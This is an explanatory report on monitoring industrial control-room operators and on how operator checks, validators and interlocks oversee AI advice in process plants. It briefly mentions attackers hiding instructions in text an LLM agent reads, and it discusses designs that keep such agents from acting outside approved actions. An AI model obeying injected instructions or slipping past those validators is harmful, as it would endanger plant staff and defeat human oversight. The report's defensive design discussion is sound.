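*Managing the unexpected* trained a Bayesian network to predict failed runs from the logs of the 87 participants in the formaldehyde experiment. The researchers repeatedly split the runs at random, training the network on one part and testing it on the rest. On average, 23 of the 82 runs in a test set were failures. The network flagged about 21 runs, of which 18 were real failures, and missed the other 5. Overall it was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 72% for a model that always predicted success.

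The result is of limited use for prevention because the network mostly judged finished runs. It used the total number of alarms in a run, which nobody knows until the run is over. A control room would need that judgement after the first few minutes. The random splits also may not have kept each person's three runs together, so the researchers may have tested the network on people it had already learned from.

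The most informative variables say little about the operator. The researchers measured how much each one reduced uncertainty about the outcome, with 0 meaning not at all:

| Variable | Score |
|---|---|
| Number of alarms | 0.26 |
| Which of the three scenarios it was | 0.20 |
| Alarms acknowledged | 0.08 |
| Displays opened | 0.05 |
| Response time | 0.04 |

The two highest-scoring variables mainly reflect how much trouble the plant was in, although a poor response also causes more alarms. Reaction time, the time to the first corrective step, did not help predict failure at all in this experiment, so it would have been a poor basis for a manager to rank operators.

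Abbas and colleagues tried to predict failure during a run with a hidden Markov model, which represents a system as moving between a few states that nobody observes directly. The model learns how likely each state is to follow another and which readings each state tends to produce, then infers the most likely state from the readings. Here the readings were process values, alarms and the operator's actions. One of the model's three hidden states came to indicate a coming failure, with 95.8% accuracy in the scenario with the alarm flood.

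Most people failed that scenario, so even a model that always predicted failure would have scored well above half. Abbas and colleagues do not describe testing the model on participants it had not been trained on, and their 47 participants were students without expert knowledge. They also acknowledge that they do not yet know what the hidden states mean. The state that preceded failure could equally reflect an overwhelmed person or a reactor that was already too hot to save.

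### Why most warnings would be wrong

Accuracy in an experiment overstates how useful a detector will be at work, because experimenters make overload and failure common, while in a real control room they are rare. Suppose software judges an operator's workload every five minutes, and the operator is overloaded in 2% of the intervals. The detector catches 90% of the overload and gives a false warning in 10% of the normal intervals. In 10,000 intervals:

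1. The operator is overloaded in 200, and the detector gives a warning in 180 of them.
2. The operator is fine in 9,800, and the detector gives a warning in 980 of them.
3. Of the 1,160 warnings, 180 are right, which is about 16%.

A 12-hour shift has 144 such intervals. The operator would get about 17 warnings, of which two or three would be right. The share depends heavily on how common overload is:

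| Intervals with overload | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|
| 2% | 16% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 40% | 86% |

A detector that runs only during abnormal situations would therefore be right much more often. But by then everyone in the control room already knows the operator is busy, so the warning adds less.

The same arithmetic applies to the failure predictions in *Managing the unexpected*. The network's warnings were right 84% of the time in a test where 28% of runs failed. If only 2% of real upsets ended in failure and the network made errors at the same rates, about 21% of its warnings would be right.

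Counting warnings per person would be a poor way to compare operators, because the one with the most warnings may be the one the sensors fit least. With the same detector, an operator who is never overloaded gets about 14 warnings a shift, and one who is overloaded 4% of the time gets about 19. If the detector misreads an operator's eyes and gives false warnings in 20% of normal intervals, that operator gets about 29 without ever being overloaded.

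### What monitoring could prevent

A good argument for monitoring is that lapses of attention cause shutdowns. *Biosignal-Based Attention Monitoring to Support Nuclear Operator Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that human error caused about 20% of the unplanned shutdowns at South Korean nuclear plants between 2000 and 2011, and that insufficient attention was the largest cause of those errors, at over 26%. Together, these figures suggest that inattention caused roughly 5% of all unplanned shutdowns. That is worth reducing, but even a perfect attention monitor could prevent no more than that share at those plants.

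Mental fatigue can also build up without the person noticing, as *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues, 2025) points out, using air traffic control as its main example. A prompt to take a break could therefore help an operator who would not have asked for one. During an alarm flood, software could use an estimate of the operator's workload to hide minor alarms or send some of the work to a colleague.

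Records can protect operators too. At Milford Haven, the alarm count made it much harder to blame the accident on careless staff. Without such records, an investigation may have little more than the operator's memory to weigh against the employer's account.

Nobody has yet shown that monitoring operators prevents accidents, but some of its drawbacks begin as soon as the sensors are switched on. Pereira and colleagues found no validated industrial system that combines live estimates of workers' condition, changes to their work and feedback from the workers. Abbas and colleagues propose using their predictions to alert the operator, advise a supervisor or offer to automate the recovery, but they have not tested whether any of these would have prevented the failures.

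### When a safety record becomes a personnel file

The volunteers in these experiments gave informed consent and could walk away, but an operator who depends on the employer for a salary is less free to refuse. Refusing to wear a sensor may look like having something to hide, especially when everyone else on the shift has agreed. Even if the employer sincerely offers a choice, the operator cannot be sure that a refusal will not count against them at the next promotion.

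The purpose of monitoring can also change after the operator agrees to it. Suppose a plant installs an eye tracker to detect fatigue on night shifts, and a year later the owner has to cut two posts. A manager will be tempted to use the tracker's records, which already rank operators by hours of "low attention" and look objective. Abbas and colleagues recognise part of this problem and warn that giving supervisors information about an operator's state needs careful ethical thought. The data may also reveal things the employer did not set out to learn, such as illness or use of medication, since both can affect heart rate and sleepiness.

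Grzeszczuk and colleagues write that users may fear that monitoring will be used to evaluate and eliminate operators. Pereira and colleagues warn that monitoring people's bodies without transparency can cause distrust over job security and privacy. This fear matters for safety as well as fairness, because an operator who expects a record of tiredness to count against them is less likely to admit being tired or to ask a colleague to take over. The employer then loses its most direct source of information about the operator's tiredness.

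Being watched can itself cause stress, which a sensor cannot easily separate from the strain of the work. In *Intelligent chemical production mode occupational health risk identification, assessment and intervention study*, based on a petrochemical site, Shen and Xu (2026) note that false alarms from intelligent systems also cause repeated stress responses in staff. They mean alarms in general, but a false warning about one's own fitness to work is unlikely to be less stressful.

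Operators may also change their behaviour to score better. If a manager rewards fast acknowledgement, operators can acknowledge every alarm at once without reading it. If the score depends on response time, they have a reason to move a valve before they understand the fault. The skilled participants whom Balaji and colleagues studied instead nudged the valve and waited to see how the process reacted, so a system that scored them on speed would have marked them down for good practice.

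No study seems to have measured how often control-room operators game such scores. *Evaluating User Safety Aspects of AI-Based Systems in Industrial Occupational Safety* (Huber, Anzengruber-Tanase and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder, unintentional case from a construction-site trial of a smart helmet with a fall detector. The detector was heavy, so workers attached it to other parts of their bodies, and it then reported falls that had not happened.

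### Cameras that check for helmets

Outside the control room, employers mostly watch workers with cameras. Huber and colleagues reviewed 20 research papers on AI for workplace safety and ten commercial products. All ten products used computer vision to check whether workers had the required protective equipment and to keep them out of danger zones.

The systems work in much the same way. A model trained on labelled pictures finds people in each video frame and checks each one for a helmet, goggles or a high-visibility vest. If something is missing, the software sends an alert. Products differ in what happens next, which matters more to the worker than the detection does. The software can sound a buzzer beside the worker, who puts the helmet on, or it can message a supervisor. Huber and colleagues describe a research system for construction sites that alerts the safety supervisor and records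 each worker's safe and unsafe activities in a database for later analysis. Another system, for electric power construction, can identify people and detect smoking as well as missing equipment.

Using cameras to detect missing helmets is easier to justify than using software to infer operators' mental states. A missing helmet is visible, so the worker can check and dispute the finding, and a rule already requires the helmet. A camera can also apply that rule to everyone, including managers. But when violations are rare, many alerts can be false, as with alerts for rare overload, so someone has to look at the picture before blaming anyone.

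The main danger is that monitoring gradually comes to serve other purposes. A camera that checks for helmets can also time breaks, record who talks to whom and show how long an operator was away from the panel. Huber and colleagues list support for legal proceedings among the possible advantages of footage recorded after an incident. Such footage could help an injured worker prove what happened, or help an employer argue that the worker was at fault.

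Safety software can help people without watching them. Huber and colleagues also describe a device that recognises safety signs in a chemical plant and draws the wearer's attention to them. Its information is about the plant and goes to the worker, not the employer.

### What the law allows

The European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work since 2 February 2025, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. Guidelines the European Commission issued that month interpret the exception narrowly, so that safety covers protecting life and health but not property, and general monitoring of stress at work does not qualify.

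The ban does not cover fatigue detection. An introductory note to the Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion, and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A fatigue monitor for control-room operators is closely comparable to these systems.

Mental workload is harder to classify because the Act's examples don't mention it. A system that uses a pupil camera to report only high workload during an alarm flood probably resembles a fatigue monitor. If the system used the same camera to report frustration or anxiety, the employer would need the safety exception. The category depends on what the software infers, not on which sensor it uses.

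The AI Act also treats AI as high-risk if it monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, or assigns tasks based on individual behaviour or traits. The second category could include software that moves work away from an operator it classifies as overloaded. Employers that use such systems must arrange competent human oversight, keep the system's logs and inform workers and their representatives beforehand. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027. They may not apply yet, but a system bought now will probably still be running when they do.

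The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, already covers all of these systems, including ordinary logs that identify an operator:

- **Consent.** It is rarely a valid basis at work, because of the imbalance of power between employer and employee. The employer usually needs another legal ground and has to show that the monitoring is necessary for its purpose.
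- **Reuse.** Data collected for one purpose may not serve an incompatible one. An employer that collected gaze data to prevent accidents would therefore have difficulty justifying its use in choosing whom to dismiss.
- **Health data.** Information about a person's health, which fatigue estimates can amount to, has stricter protection.
- **Automated decisions.** The regulation restricts decisions with serious effects, such as dismissal, that a machine makes alone.

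Regulators enforce the necessity test. In February 2024 the British data protection regulator, which applies a similar law, ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record attendance. The company had not shown why less intrusive methods, such as identity cards, would not be enough. A plant owner who wants EEG headsets should expect to be asked why alarm counts, shorter shifts or a second person at the panel would not be enough.

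Works councils, which represent employees within a company, can block a system in some countries. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, before it introduces technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. German courts consider whether the technology is capable of monitoring, regardless of what the employer intends, so a log that records who acknowledged which alarm can fall under the rule. Dutch works councils also have a right of consent. In many other countries, employers only have to inform or consult staff.

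The United States has no general federal law on monitoring at work. Federal disability law limits medical examinations of employees to those that are job-related and necessary for the business, which might cover an EEG headset. Most of the specific rules come from the states:

| State | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Written notice and a signed release before a company collects fingerprints, iris scans or face geometry | In force since 2008 |
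| Illinois | Notice to employees when the employer uses AI in decisions such as discipline and discharge, and a ban on discriminatory effects | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California | Neural data counts as sensitive personal information under the state's privacy law, which covers employees of larger businesses | In force since 1 January 2025 |
| California | Notice, access and, with exceptions, a right to opt out when technology largely replaces human judgment in major employment decisions | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 |
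| New York | Written notice that the employer monitors phone, email or internet use | In force since May 2022 |

These rules cover data from unusual sensors better than ordinary data. A record of where an operator looks is not obviously a scan of the iris or face, and a log of acknowledged alarms is neither an email nor a brain signal. An American employer could therefore face fewer legal limits when scoring operators from logs than when scanning their fingerprints at the gate, although the score could do them more harm.

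### Designs that do less harm

The owner can begin by measuring the plant. Since the number of alarms and the type of upset predicted failure better than anything the operator did, the owner can get much of the useful information without watching anyone. If one unit produces 40 alarms an hour on most nights, its operators are likely to be overloaded whoever they are, and the remedy is to fix the alarms. Shen and Xu found that information overload was among the factors that most affected health risk at the site they studied. A manager can measure and reduce it without keeping a file on each person.

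When the owner needs data about people, reporting it by team reduces the risk to individuals. An average over twelve operators and a month of night shifts can show that the rota is too tiring without revealing who was tired on the 14th. Averages do not protect individuals when the team is very small. If one person runs the panel at night, last night's team figure is that person's figure. A plant could agree on a minimum, such as eight people and four weeks, below which the software shows no figures.

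Processing data on the device limits what can leak or be reused for another purpose. A workstation can calculate an operator's blink rate, keep the result for ten minutes and delete the images without sending them. Neither the employer nor a hacker can then search the images. The protection ends if the device sends the result to a server under the operator's login, because a stored result is still personal data even without the images. Shen and Xu criticise engineering studies that treat workers' interviews and physiological data as ordinary inputs and overlook how easily someone could trace them to a person.

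The software could also show its estimate only to the operator, who could act on a message such as "You have been on this screen for 15 minutes and three other alarms are waiting" or dismiss it. A false warning would then take a moment's attention instead of leading to a conversation with a manager, and operators would have little reason to manipulate a measure that nobody else sees. Grzeszczuk and colleagues argue that monitoring should above all support the people it monitors, and that openness about it may make it more acceptable. They add that gaze maps recorded to study fatigue can help improve the layout of a workstation, so operators can also benefit from the recordings.

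An operator who has fallen asleep will not read private feedback, and exhaustion may lead an operator to dismiss it. The employer and operators could agree in advance on a narrow exception to this privacy. If an operator's eyes stay closed for several seconds and they do not answer a prompt, the system calls a colleague in the control room to check on them, without needing to inform the personnel department.

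A written agreement should cover whatever data remains. It can list the permitted uses, name who may see the records, set a deletion date and rule out discipline based on the estimates. Operators should be able to see their own data and correct the interpretation, for example by noting that they opened six displays because a field operator had asked them to. Investigators may still need the records after a serious accident, so the agreement should provide for that in advance. Pereira and colleagues also recommend consulting workers before deployment, letting them override the system, and testing whether both measures protect their autonomy.

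Training is the best place to start monitoring operators. Upsets are more frequent on a simulator than in a running plant, so a larger share of the warnings will be right, and a wrong one does little harm. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest using their measures to assess expertise during training, and an instructor could replay the gaze record to show a trainee which trend they missed. Grzeszczuk and colleagues propose moving from simple simulations to real work in stages and dropping measurements that prove irrelevant or duplicated. An EEG headset that adds no information beyond the number of alarms, for example, would be dropped before it reached the control room.

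## Does an operator's check on the AI count as a separate safeguard?

Plant owners want to know whether operators are tired or distracted partly because their safety calculations include those operators. An engineer estimating how often a vessel might burst usually counts the person who answers the alarm as a protection layer and assigns that person a failure probability, as they would for a valve. AI advice changes that probability. The AI can also cause the upset the operator has to handle, and the operator may be relying on the same AI to diagnose it.

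### Multiplying the layers

The usual calculation is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). It starts with the frequency of an initiating event, such as a control valve that sticks open, and multiplies it by the probability that each layer fails when the plant needs it:

accident frequency = f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In a hypothetical plant, the initiating event happens 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator fails to correct it 1 time in 10, and the automatic shutdown system fails 1 time in 100. The accident rate is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or one accident in 10,000 years.

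The UK's Health and Safety Executive accepts that an alarm and the operator's response together can reduce a risk by a factor of up to 10. If a plant claims a larger reduction, the regulator treats the alarm as part of a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a stricter standard.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates is valid only if the layers are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. Suppose the operator's display and the shutdown system share a level transmitter, which is stuck at a normal reading in 1 upset in 200. Neither layer can respond in those upsets, so together they fail in about 0.6% of upsets instead of the 0.1% obtained by multiplying, and accidents become six times as frequent.

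A person can also be a common cause of failure. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, lists what operators did at British fuel depots like the one at Buncefield that caught fire in 2005. They worked out how much space a tank had left, chose the tank, watched it fill and stopped the flow. They also provided the safeguards by checking the levels and answering the alarms. After the fire, depots had a final electromechanical layer and no longer relied on operators alone.

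A common rule in LOPA gives no credit to an operator for correcting their own error. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) explain in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs* that whatever caused the error, such as fatigue, distraction or a gap in knowledge, may still be there when the operator needs to correct it.

### Where the AI belongs in the calculation

Dowell (2018) argues in *Understanding IPL Boundaries* that a layer's failure probability has to cover everything inside its boundary. An operator's layer includes the alarm, the display and the valve the operator closes. If the operator uses AI advice to decide what to do, the AI is inside the boundary too.

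Suppose the AI in the illustrative plant gives wrong advice in 10% of upsets. Operators follow wrong advice 70% of the time and then fail. When the advice is right, they still fail 5% of the time, half as often as they did without AI. Their overall failure rate is:

0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.07 + 0.045 = 11.5%

The advice gave no overall benefit, even though it was right nine times out of ten and made operators twice as reliable when it was right. The result is much worse if the AI's own error caused the upset, because the AI will probably misdiagnose it. Its advice is then wrong every time, and operators fail 70% of the time.

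| Case | Operator's layer fails | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 10,000 years |
| AI advises on an upset that it did not cause | 11.5% | 8,700 years |
| AI caused the upset and advises on it | 70% | 1,400 years |
| Engineer wrongly counts the AI and the operator as two layers | 10% × 10% = 1% | 100,000 years |

The last row gives an accident rate less than one-eleventh of the true rate in the second row. The mistake is easy to make because each of the two figures used looks reasonable.

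All these numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. The 70% is at least plausible, because in the mammography experiment the most experienced radiologists erred 54% of the time when they saw wrong suggestions, and the least experienced 80%. With the other figures unchanged, the advice helps if the AI is wrong in fewer than about 1 upset in 13. If it were wrong in 2% of upsets, the operators' failure rate would fall to 6.3%. A more accurate AI would also cause fewer upsets of its own, but accuracy alone would not make operators better at catching the remaining ones.

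*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) compares LOPA with a Bayesian network, a more detailed method that can represent how one failure affects another, on a vessel that separates gas from liquid. "AI" in that paper mostly means ordinary automatic control. Using LOPA, which multiplies the failure probabilities of four layers (control, operator intervention, the safety system and manual shutdown), the paper estimated the probability of an accident at 1 in 10 million. The Bayesian network's estimate was between 76 and 1,100 times higher.

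Part of that gap comes from different input data, so it does not measure the effect of dependence. But the LOPA figure gives separate credit for operator intervention and manual shutdown, which the same person may well carry out. Counting that person once, at the 1-in-10 figure, gives 1 in 100,000, which is within the Bayesian network's range. The match may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows how much safer a result can look when one extra layer is counted.

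### Three views of the operator's role

Faisal Khan, a process-safety researcher at Texas A&M University (not the Khan of the FaultExplainer study), argues for "intelligence augmentation", in which AI supports a person who makes the decision. Texas A&M's *Engineers Explore Intelligence Augmentation To Improve Safety* describes how he and five colleagues would divide the work. AI would analyse live data, predict maintenance needs and detect faults, and people would contribute broader understanding, including of ethical and social factors. AIChE's *Enhancing Process Safety in Industry 4.0* (2024) gives their reasons for not relying on AI alone: it is opaque, adapts poorly, is easily thrown off by small disturbances, and needs examples of similar incidents because it learns from historical data.

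Khan and his colleagues expect augmentation to reduce incidents, but they have not measured this effect. Their list of risks includes human error, biased judgment and conflict between the human's decision and the AI's, so they do not treat the person as a guarantee of safety.

Other researchers doubt that an operator's check always gives people real control. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight creates an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, prefer "meaningful human control" to "human oversight", the term in the EU's AI Act. They take oversight to require a system that lets people monitor and intervene, and meaningful control to also require an organisation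 and a design that keep people able to do so.

Wheatley (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Abnormal Situation Management*, expects regulators to go on accepting human control as a protection layer for now. But he also expects AI to make it harder for operators to tell which changes come from the process and which from the AI's own corrections. If he is right about both, plants will keep claiming full credit for a layer that is getting weaker.

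In the illustrative plant, the operator's check adds little protection when the AI causes the upset and operators mostly follow its advice. There is one accident in 1,400 years, compared with one in 1,000 with no operator. The safety calculation assumes that the operator cuts the risk tenfold, but the check cuts it by less than a third.

A third option is to let the AI act alone within limits. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) report that railway operators are exploring systems that detect a disruption, choose a new schedule and carry it out. Supervisors review the systems' performance and adjust settings such as priorities and delay thresholds. The railways are also exploring joint systems, in which the AI and the dispatcher each propose solutions and check the other's.

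The railway example is hard to apply to industrial plants, because a bad rescheduling decision will usually make trains late, while a bad valve movement can release toxic gas. But an owner who lets AI act alone at least has to stop counting the operator as a safeguard. In the illustrative plant, the owner would then need another safeguard that fails no more than 1 time in 10 to bring the risk back to one accident in 10,000 years.

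Much of this disagreement is about how much time people have to check the AI. Augmentation suits forecasts that an engineer has days to review. If a reactor will trip in two minutes, a person can do little more than approve the AI's suggestion, and the plant is safer if nobody relies on that approval as a safeguard.

### When the operator and the AI disagree

Khan, his former doctoral student He Wen and several colleagues have tried to model what happens when the two reach different conclusions. Wen calls the AI a second decision-maker in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (2023) and argues that people overlook these conflicts because faults mask them. The model distinguishes three kinds:

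- In an observation conflict, the operator's gauge shows 50 centimetres of oil and the AI's sensor shows 54.
- In an interpretation conflict, both have the same reading, but the operator blames a dirty sensor and the AI's output is that the tank is filling.
- In an action conflict, one opens a valve while the other closes it.

In the doctoral thesis *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict*, Wen (2023) simulated an AI and an operator sharing control of a two-phase separator, a vessel in which oil settles at the bottom and gas collects above it. The vessel is a metre tall, and the AI controller should keep the oil at half a metre. The controller gets the level from a pressure transmitter, and the operator reads it from a tube on the vessel. Either can move the valve that lets oil in. A standard control loop stood in for the AI and a simpler one for the operator.

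Wen then made the transmitter drift three times:

| Transmitter | Operator's gauge | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Normal | The operator suspected sand in the transmitter and flushed it. The reading recovered. |
| Falling | Falling, but by a clearly different amount | The controller opened the valve while the operator tried to hold it back. After five minutes the operator reset the transmitter, and the level recovered. |
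| Rising | Falling | The controller closed the valve while the operator opened it. After more than seven minutes the valve broke and opened fully. The vessel overflowed 20 seconds later. |

The operator's gauge was more accurate in all three cases. In the first two, the operator ended the conflict with the controller by repairing the transmitter. In the third, the operator tried to override the valve but didn't repair the transmitter, so the controller kept acting on a false level.

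Wen also gave each conflict a risk score. It starts from the disagreement d, the controller's reading minus the operator's. Normal readings vary with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and a conflict begins when the disagreement exceeds that. For a positive disagreement, the conflict probability is

P = (F(d) − 0.841) / (1 − 0.841)

where F(d) is the share of normal disagreements that are smaller than d. It equals 0.841 at one standard deviation, so P runs from 0 at that point to almost 1 for a large disagreement. Wen calculates the severity from P and multiplies the two. In the third conflict, the score was 0.50 when the alarm went off and 0.77 only 20 seconds later. The thesis concludes that a conflict can become severe too quickly for an operator to respond effectively.

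That conclusion is stronger than the simulation supports. The severity depends only on the size of the disagreement, so a gap of 5 centimetres scores the same in a half-full vessel as in one about to overflow. The simulated operator had more than seven minutes between the alarm and the broken valve. Because both sides were simple control formulas, the simulation can show how a conflict might cause an accident, but not how often operators and AI would come into conflict.

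The score also doesn't capture the main danger in the illustrative plant, which is that an operator accepts wrong advice. The operator then agrees with the AI, so the conflict score is zero. A control room with very few conflicts might have an excellent AI, or operators who have stopped checking it.

*Assessment of Situation Awareness Conflict Risk between Human and AI* (Wen, Amin and colleagues, 2023) describes a related simulation that combined a faulty sensor with an error in the controller's logic. The simulated operator repaired the sensor, but the oil level kept swinging because the logic was still wrong. The operator then misjudged the situation and overcorrected. On the screen, the logic error looked like an ordinary fault. Operators of a real plant would have the same difficulty, because a bad AI decision and a sticking valve can both make a level swing.

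### Who should prevail?

Action conflicts like the third one can only happen if the operator cannot overrule the controller. Wen makes this a condition of the model, in which the two have equal priority or the controller has the higher one. Giving the operator the final say would therefore have prevented the broken valve. Wen also cites the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which automation acting on a faulty sensor pushed the aircraft into a dive and prevented the pilots from recovering.

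But the operator is not always right. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of upsets and the operator, working alone, in 80%, and that their errors are independent. Only the AI is right in 18% of upsets, and only the operator is right in 8%. The AI is therefore right in about 69% of the cases where exactly one of them is, and always following the operator would give the wrong answer in most of those cases.

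The odds change if the operator knows something the AI does not, as with the gauge in the separator. The consequences of each mistake matter even more. If the operator wants to shut down and the AI recommends carrying on, the operator has only a 31% chance of being right. But if we count a needless shutdown as a loss of 1 and an accident as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 31 from carrying on and less than 1 from shutting down.

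This supports an asymmetric rule. The operator, the AI and the safety instrumented system should each be able to move the plant to a safe state, and none should be able to stop another from doing so. The rule would cause some needless shutdowns and restarts.

It also fails when neither side proposes a shutdown and there is no obviously safe direction. In a separator, too much oil causes an overflow and too little can let gas escape through the oil outlet. In these disputes, the operator alone should control the valve until someone has consulted a third source, such as a second transmitter or a colleague at the vessel, to find out which reading is wrong.

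Wen and Khan (2024), in *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems*, adapt the ways people resolve conflicts among themselves for use by AI. Their model looks for the strategy that minimises the risk from the conflict. That is a reasonable goal if the conflict itself can break a valve, but an AI that gives way to a mistaken operator also ends the conflict without making the plant safer.

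### What a check needs to be real

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a person's presence alone is not enough. They describe three levels of oversight. At the first and simplest, people take over when the AI fails. At the second, they notice its errors and decide whether to override it. At the third and hardest, they rely on it just enough that the two together do better than either alone. An owner who wants to count the operator's check on AI advice as a separate safeguard needs at least the second level, which requires the operator to have independent information, time, skill and authority.

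Bridges and colleagues illustrate independent information with a site that stores liquid in spherical tanks, where the hazard is that an operator fails to switch tanks before one runs low. The ordinary level display and its alarm do not count as a separate safeguard, because the operator was already using that display when the mistake happened. A separate transmitter with its own alarm can count, since it leaves more than an hour to switch. For the same reason, an operator's check on an AI diagnosis counts only if it relies on an instrument that the AI does not use. Chambers adds that the operator's response must not depend on a valve that another safeguard uses, because if the valve sticks, both fail.

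The operator also needs enough time. Bridges and colleagues usually allow no more than half the time between the deviation and the accident for the response. They want that to be more than 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and more than 10 if someone has to go into the plant. Johnsen and Park likewise observe that it can take 10 minutes to understand a critical situation and act correctly. Bridges and colleagues accept the 1-in-10 failure rate without further calculation only if all of these are true:

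- The operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act.
- There are explicit criteria and instructions for the response.
- The response does not involve several people.
- The operator can see whether the action is working.

An early AI warning can help the operator pass the 15-minute test. If the ordinary alarm leaves 10 minutes and the AI warns 10 minutes earlier, the operator has 20. But when the AI misses the problem, the operator has only the original 10, so the owner should not claim the extra time without evidence of how often the warning comes.

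An operator's time for checking ends before the accident happens, because an action takes time to work. Mussi and colleagues call the latest useful moment for a decision the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs. If a reactor will trip in 12 minutes and extra cooling takes 4 minutes to work, the operator has to decide within 8. A display could show the time left to decide beside the AI's advice, so the operator knows whether there is still time to check it.

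Gaube and colleagues recommend a second level of oversight, in which developers or engineers look for patterns over days or weeks, such as a model gradually becoming less accurate. An engineer could review every case in which an operator overruled the AI, and a sample of the cases in which nobody did. These reviews may prevent future accidents, but they are too slow to stop one that is already developing, so they do not count as a protection layer in LOPA.

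Showing that operators have the skill to respond is harder than showing that they have enough time. Bridges and colleagues want plants to train every operator who might have to respond, including those who cover for absences, and to keep drill records that support the claimed failure rate. Even if operators never fail a drill, it takes 29 drills to show with 95% confidence that they fail less than 1 time in 10, because operators who failed 1 time in 10 would have just under a 5% chance of passing 29 in a row. With one drill a year each, 20 operators would need about a year and a half.

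The drills also have to include wrong advice, and operators should not know which drills contain it. If the AI is right in every drill, the records will show only the illustrative plant's 5% failure rate, not the 70%. Chambers asks how anyone can establish that operators remain as reliable as they were at the start. The question becomes more pressing if AI takes over most of the diagnosis they used to practise.

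Operators also need the authority to act on their doubts. They must be able to take a valve off AI control in one step and see that the AI no longer controls it. They should not have to fear blame for a reasonable decision that turns out wrong. Johnsen and Park recommend the "just culture" of aviation, which EU law defines as one where front-line staff are not punished for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence and wilful violations are not tolerated. If operators have to justify shutting down against the AI's advice, but not following advice that leads to a trip, they will learn to follow the advice.

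## How can engineers limit the harm a wrong AI output can do?

Operators will sometimes accept a wrong AI output, so engineers also try to limit the harm it can do to the plant. In the usual design, the AI model can request only actions from a short list, and a separate check, called a validator, accepts or rejects each request before it reaches the plant. The model has no access to the safety instrumented system. Experiments on simulated plants in 2026 suggest that this design works fairly well, but their results differ on how much the validator helps.

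### A short list of actions and a separate check

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, describe the design in general terms. The language model can propose an action but cannot carry it out:

1. Monitoring software detects a fault and passes the readings, alarms and relevant facts about the plant to the model.
2. The model proposes an action in a fixed format that a program can read.
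3. The validator accepts or rejects the proposal.
4. If the validator accepts it, the control system applies the action. If not, the model receives the reason and may try again.
5. After a set number of rejections, a fallback that engineers prepared in advance takes over.

Regulatory control keeps running throughout. In Alhazmi's experiment on the Tennessee Eastman process, the model could choose only one of these actions each time it ran:

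- change one of nine setpoints, within a set range and by a limited amount
- switch on one of the plant's two advanced controls
- start one of four prepared procedures, such as cutting production by 25% or 50% in stages
- do nothing
- shut the plant down in an orderly way

Engineers can restrict the model's output to a list of permitted actions. If the list doesn't include opening a valve to 80%, the model cannot request that, however badly it reasons. The list also limits what an attacker could achieve by hiding an instruction in text that the model reads, a threat that Vyas and colleagues consider credible. But the list alone is not enough, because some permitted actions do harm at the wrong moment, such as raising production while cooling is failing.

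Engineers have tried three kinds of validator for AI proposals. Fixed rules compare a proposal with written limits and procedures. They are fast and always give the same answer for the same input, but they do not predict how the plant will respond. For example, a new temperature setpoint can be within its permitted range but unreachable because the cooling valve is already fully open. A simulation would catch that because it starts from the plant's current state and calculates the effect of the action, but it takes longer. A language-model judge assesses the proposal and the evidence without calculating what the action would do.

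Fixed rules can cover more than numerical limits. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules that OperAItor uses. A proposal is disqualified unless it is complete, cites evidence that exists in the plant's records, identifies the hazard, stays within the model's authority and follows the procedure. The rules judge the action separately from the diagnosis, because a model can correctly diagnose a loss of reactor cooling and still propose a change that relies on a suspect flow meter. Waiting, checking a reading and calling for help all count as valid proposals. The model's authority can shrink during an upset, but the model cannot enlarge it by giving reasons for a bigger action.

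In OperAItor's simulated plant, the safety instrumented system consists of eleven interlocks, each of which forces certain valves or pumps into a set position when a reading crosses a limit. The AI agents cannot change those limits, and an interlock's command overrides theirs. But a vent can still fail to open when an interlock orders it to, because the vent itself may be stuck. The simulation also gives the interlocks the true state of the plant even when the ordinary sensors are wrong, whereas the sensors of a real safety system can fail.

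In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in several other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. Marcus Fowler, a security executive at Darktrace Federal, reads the guidance as urging caution about using language models as the primary means of making safety decisions, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*.

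### A reasoning model runs the Tennessee Eastman plant

A language model kept Alhazmi's simulated plant running through a reactant disturbance that had shut it down when nobody responded. The pressure alarm triggered the model, which diagnosed a reactant imbalance and tested a remedy on a simulator. It then switched on the advanced control that corrects the reactant mix, and the change took effect three minutes after the alarm. The model later cut production and adjusted the reactor level.

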